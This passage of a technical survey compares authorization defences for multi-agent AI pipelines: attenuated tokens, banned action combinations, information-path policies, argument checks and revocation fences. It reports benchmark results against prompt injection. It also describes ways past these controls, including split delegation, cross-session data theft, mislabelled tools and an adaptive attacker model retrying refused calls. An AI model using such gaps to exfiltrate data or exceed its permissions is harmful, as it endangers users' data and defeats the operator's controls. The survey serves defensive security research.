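At each delegation, the action $a$ and the resource $r$ stay the same, the number of permitted calls $b$ and the expiry time $e$ can't increase, and the number of further delegations $d$ must fall. Before it allows a call, a gateway follows the chain from the last token back to the first and checks every signature, limit and revocation.

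Because $r' = r$, an agent with a token for all customer records can't narrow it to one customer when it delegates. The rule $b' \le b$ limits each child separately. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the software has to keep one shared count and reserve each purchase before either agent makes it.

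Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of planted instructions.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in tasks completed when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −3.9 points |
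| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only changed the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used arguments or data fields that the policy had failed to mark as sensitive or untrusted. Each figure comes from a single run of a single-agent test, and the researchers leave attackers who adapt to the system for future work. The evidence on delegation comes from controlled scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session.

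AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and loses 30% after every refused or suspicious call. After three such calls it is

$$0.8 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.27$$

and AgentCap shuts the agent out. This slows down an attacker who is probing for gaps. But a stranger whose emails provoke three forbidden calls could also put the Reader out of service.

### Banning combinations of actions

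A token for reading customer files and a token for sending email can both be valid while an attacker uses them together to steal a file. Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, therefore remembers which types of action the agents have taken in a session. An agent's scope has four parts: permitted resources $R$, permitted types of action $A$, permitted classes of data $D$, and forbidden combinations $X$. When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second one's role:

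$$R_{\text{new}} = R \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

Types of action and classes of data narrow in the same way as resources. Permissions can therefore only shrink along the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate. If $X$ contains the pair "read confidential data" and "send outside the company", the system refuses whichever action comes second. Muruaga calls this "composition closure", but it checks one run as it happens, whereas the closure in the analysis of reachable facts calculates everything the pipeline could do.

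Muruaga tested the rules on the assumption that an attacker already controls the model. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether an attacker could have got the model to make that call.

| Attack | Success without the rules | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm through one action, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |
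| Deleting data, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Altering data, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

When Muruaga removed a single pair from $X$, the data-theft rate on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The proof that the method works also depends on the administrator having listed a necessary pair for every forbidden outcome. Direct harm remains common because a single permitted action with a bad argument can cause it, and Muruaga leaves argument checks to other tools.

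The rules also prevented some legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of completed AgentDojo tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person approved the actions that required approval. In the customer-service pipeline, the ban on reading confidential data and then sending mail would stop the Mailer from sending Anna her own file. Muruaga lets the declared task lift a ban on a pair of actions, but then that ban no longer protects the session. Bans on longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it and sending the copy to a colleague, can't be lifted this way.

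Muruaga did test adaptive attacks, but wrote them personally. Of 24 variants aimed at forbidden outcomes, 23 failed. The other read the data in one session and sent it in another, which worked because the system starts each session with an empty history.

### Rules about the path of information

Like XManDroid, SEAgent, the defence by Ji and colleagues, checks each new link against a policy for the whole system. It builds a graph of the current run, with an arrow for every message, tool call and tool result. Developers label the tools, agents and document databases in advance. A tool's labels cover what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or untrustworthy.

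A policy combines a path in the graph with a condition on the labels. The one against confused deputies reads, in simplified form:

$$\text{agent } A \to \dots \to \text{tool } B: \text{ deny if } A \text{ is unverified and } B \text{ is not of low sensitivity}$$

In the smart-home attack, the path runs from the unverified search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the unlocking. Other policies block sensitive writes after the system takes in untrusted outside content, and block emails after it has read highly sensitive personal data. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the action, so a missing policy or a wrong label can let a harmful action through.

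No attack from InjecAgent or AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, while 39% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded when there was no defence. Ji and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's design, but their main evaluation used only the fixed attacks from these collections, none of which adapted to SEAgent's policies. Persuasive text is less likely to get past a fixed rule than a model's judgement, but an attacker could look for a harmful tool that someone has labelled low-sensitivity. The only evidence for the confused-deputy policy is the smart-home case.

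The researchers measured false alarms on API-Bank, a different set of tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both of which needed at least three tools. Its false-alarm rate was 5.1% in that group and zero in the others. It solved slightly more tasks than an unprotected agent in two of the three groups, but fewer in the group that needed two tools (71% against 79%). In a version of the test that used SEAgent's memory component, it solved only 50% of the two-tool tasks, against 74% for the unprotected agent. The researchers turned the policies off for multi-agent tasks because the simulated tools had no real data behind them, so those results don't show how much legitimate cooperation between agents the policies would block.

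The policies would probably block much more in the customer-service pipeline. The Reader has to bring in untrusted mail, and the Mailer has to write to people outside, often about their own accounts. SEAgent's basic policies forbid both connections. Costa and colleagues found that similar restrictions halved an ordinary agent's success rate on AgentDojo. Ji and colleagues report only attack results on that benchmark. SEAgent's policies can also examine a tool's arguments, so an administrator could add exceptions, for example for registered addresses.

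### Checking the values in a call

Common frameworks leave such checks to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, an audit from June 2026, examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked whether a call's values were permitted before running the call. They may check that an account number is text, for instance, but not that it belongs to the right person.

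The audit demonstrated this with a simulated shop. It fed LangChain a fixed model output with an instruction to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal code made the change. Developers can add their own checks or require a person's approval, so this is a weak default and not a bug that affects every product. *Delegation Without Trust* reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen.

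ScopeGate, the control proposed in the audit, applies five rules to every call:

1. The tool must be on the policy's list.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on a list of approved ones.
3. An amount of money must be a real number between zero and a set limit.
4. Where repetition could do harm, the call must carry a key from a trusted source that identifies the operation, so that the service can recognize a repeat.
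5. Anything that fails a check or causes an error is refused.

ScopeGate refused the change of account. It also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, though an earlier version had accepted "not a number" as an amount. In a 40-round test with an adaptive attacker, the model GLM-5.2 received the reason for each refusal and tried again. None of its 29 unauthorized calls succeeded. ScopeGate blocked none of ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to estimate how often it would block legitimate calls in use.

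The lists have to come from people or ordinary software. If a model could add accounts to the approved list, an attacker could get it to add one. A fixed list is also too coarse for some tasks. A list of all registered customers would keep the Mailer from writing to strangers, but not from sending Anna's file to Ben. The check has to match the recipient to the content, which the company's software can do by looking up the address from the file's customer number.

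### Withdrawing permission while subagents are running

Suppose an employee starts a mailing and cancels it after the Orchestrator has passed the task on and the mail server has accepted some messages for later delivery. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain why the usual signs that a task has ended aren't enough.

| What the employee sees | What may still happen |
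|---|---|
| The system accepts the cancellation | Subagents and services carry on, because MCP and the Agent2Agent protocol treat cancellation as a request |
| The Orchestrator's process ends | Scheduled jobs and subagents on other computers continue |
| The server revokes the Orchestrator's token | Other tokens derived from it still work, and services complete what they have already accepted |

Revoking every permission below the Orchestrator can stop valid work, since a shared Mailer may also be working for another employee. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a central record first retires the cancelled permission so that no agent can pass it on. Each service then sets up a "fence" and refuses any later action that depends on the retired permission. The services also account for messages in transit and for anything they accepted before the fence. A shared agent may continue only with work that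 another valid permission supports. The protocol reports that the permission is no longer in use, that it still is, or that the evidence is insufficient, and it never treats a timeout as success.

In the tests, cancelling the task alone or retiring the permission alone did not stop a scheduled action from running later. Runs that also used a fence blocked the action. All 17 tests ended as the researchers had predicted, but none used a real outside service, and the protocol can't return a positive result for a service that doesn't cooperate.

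Revocation also can't recall an email that somebody has received. Zhou and Zhang add the case of a request that times out. The company can forbid a second attempt, but it doesn't know whether the first one succeeded. It should therefore treat the action as possibly done until the service confirms the outcome.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Attack it stops | Attack it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
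| Intersection along the chain (IPC Inspection) | A less privileged requester uses a deputy | Hostile replies; leaks of data already read | Blocks some legitimate requests |
| Record of callers (Quire) | The same, if the recipient checks the record | Collusion | Work for every developer |
| Policy on links (XManDroid) | Forbidden paths between apps, including collusion | Communication through files and sockets | About 13 ms per new request; false alarms |
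| Attenuated tokens (*Delegation Without Trust*, AgentCap) | A subagent exceeds its task | Misuse within the task | A broker or gateway; 2–7 points fewer tasks completed with AgentCap |
| Banned combinations (Bounded Agents) | Theft in several permitted steps | Unlisted combinations; theft across sessions | 9–14 points fewer tasks completed |
| Policy on information paths (SEAgent) | Untrusted sources influence sensitive tools | Wrong labels; missing policies | Labelling; likely to block replies to outside mail |
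| Checks on values (ScopeGate) | Forbidden accounts, recipients and amounts | Harmful content sent to an approved recipient | Lists that someone has to maintain |
| Fences at each service (Zhu and Wang) | Late actions under a withdrawn permission | Actions completed earlier | Every service has to take part |

The newer checks add negligible delay. The check in Bounded Agents took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, and the broker's check took about 2.6 microseconds, both far less than a model takes to respond. The bigger drawbacks are the difficulty of writing correct policies and the legitimate tasks that the checks prevent.

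The company would need several of these rules to answer Anna safely. Its software could issue a token for her case that covers only her record and one email to her registered address. The database and the mail server would each check the token, and a fence would stop a queued email if she withdrew her question. A planted instruction could still spoil the wording of the reply, but it couldn't change the recipient or bring in Ben's file, as long as the Orchestrator started with a fresh context.

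### What official guidance requires

MCP's authorization rules come closest to a technical requirement. *Delegation Without Trust* examined the July 2026 revision, which is based on OAuth. Each token must name the server it is meant for, so a dishonest translation server can't use its token to open the customer database. The rules don't require narrower permissions at each step between agents, or a record of the agents in the chain. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that the previous revision, from November 2025, also set no standard for checking where an argument came from or for forbidding combinations of permissions.

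Many servers don't meet even the basic requirements. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, which *Delegation Without Trust* cites, covered 7,973 servers. More than 40% offered tools without requiring a login, and all 119 OAuth servers that the researchers tested had at least one flaw.

The security organization OWASP published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. It lists risks for developers, and following it is voluntary. Muruaga, an OWASP contributor, writes that such lists identify threats but don't define how a system should enforce limits while it runs.

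In *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that a system verify each request and not trust a program merely because it is inside the company's network. This principle, called "zero trust", supports checking every tool call, but the document predates agents of this kind. A company could verify the Orchestrator's identity on every request, as NIST recommends, and still send a customer's file to a stranger.
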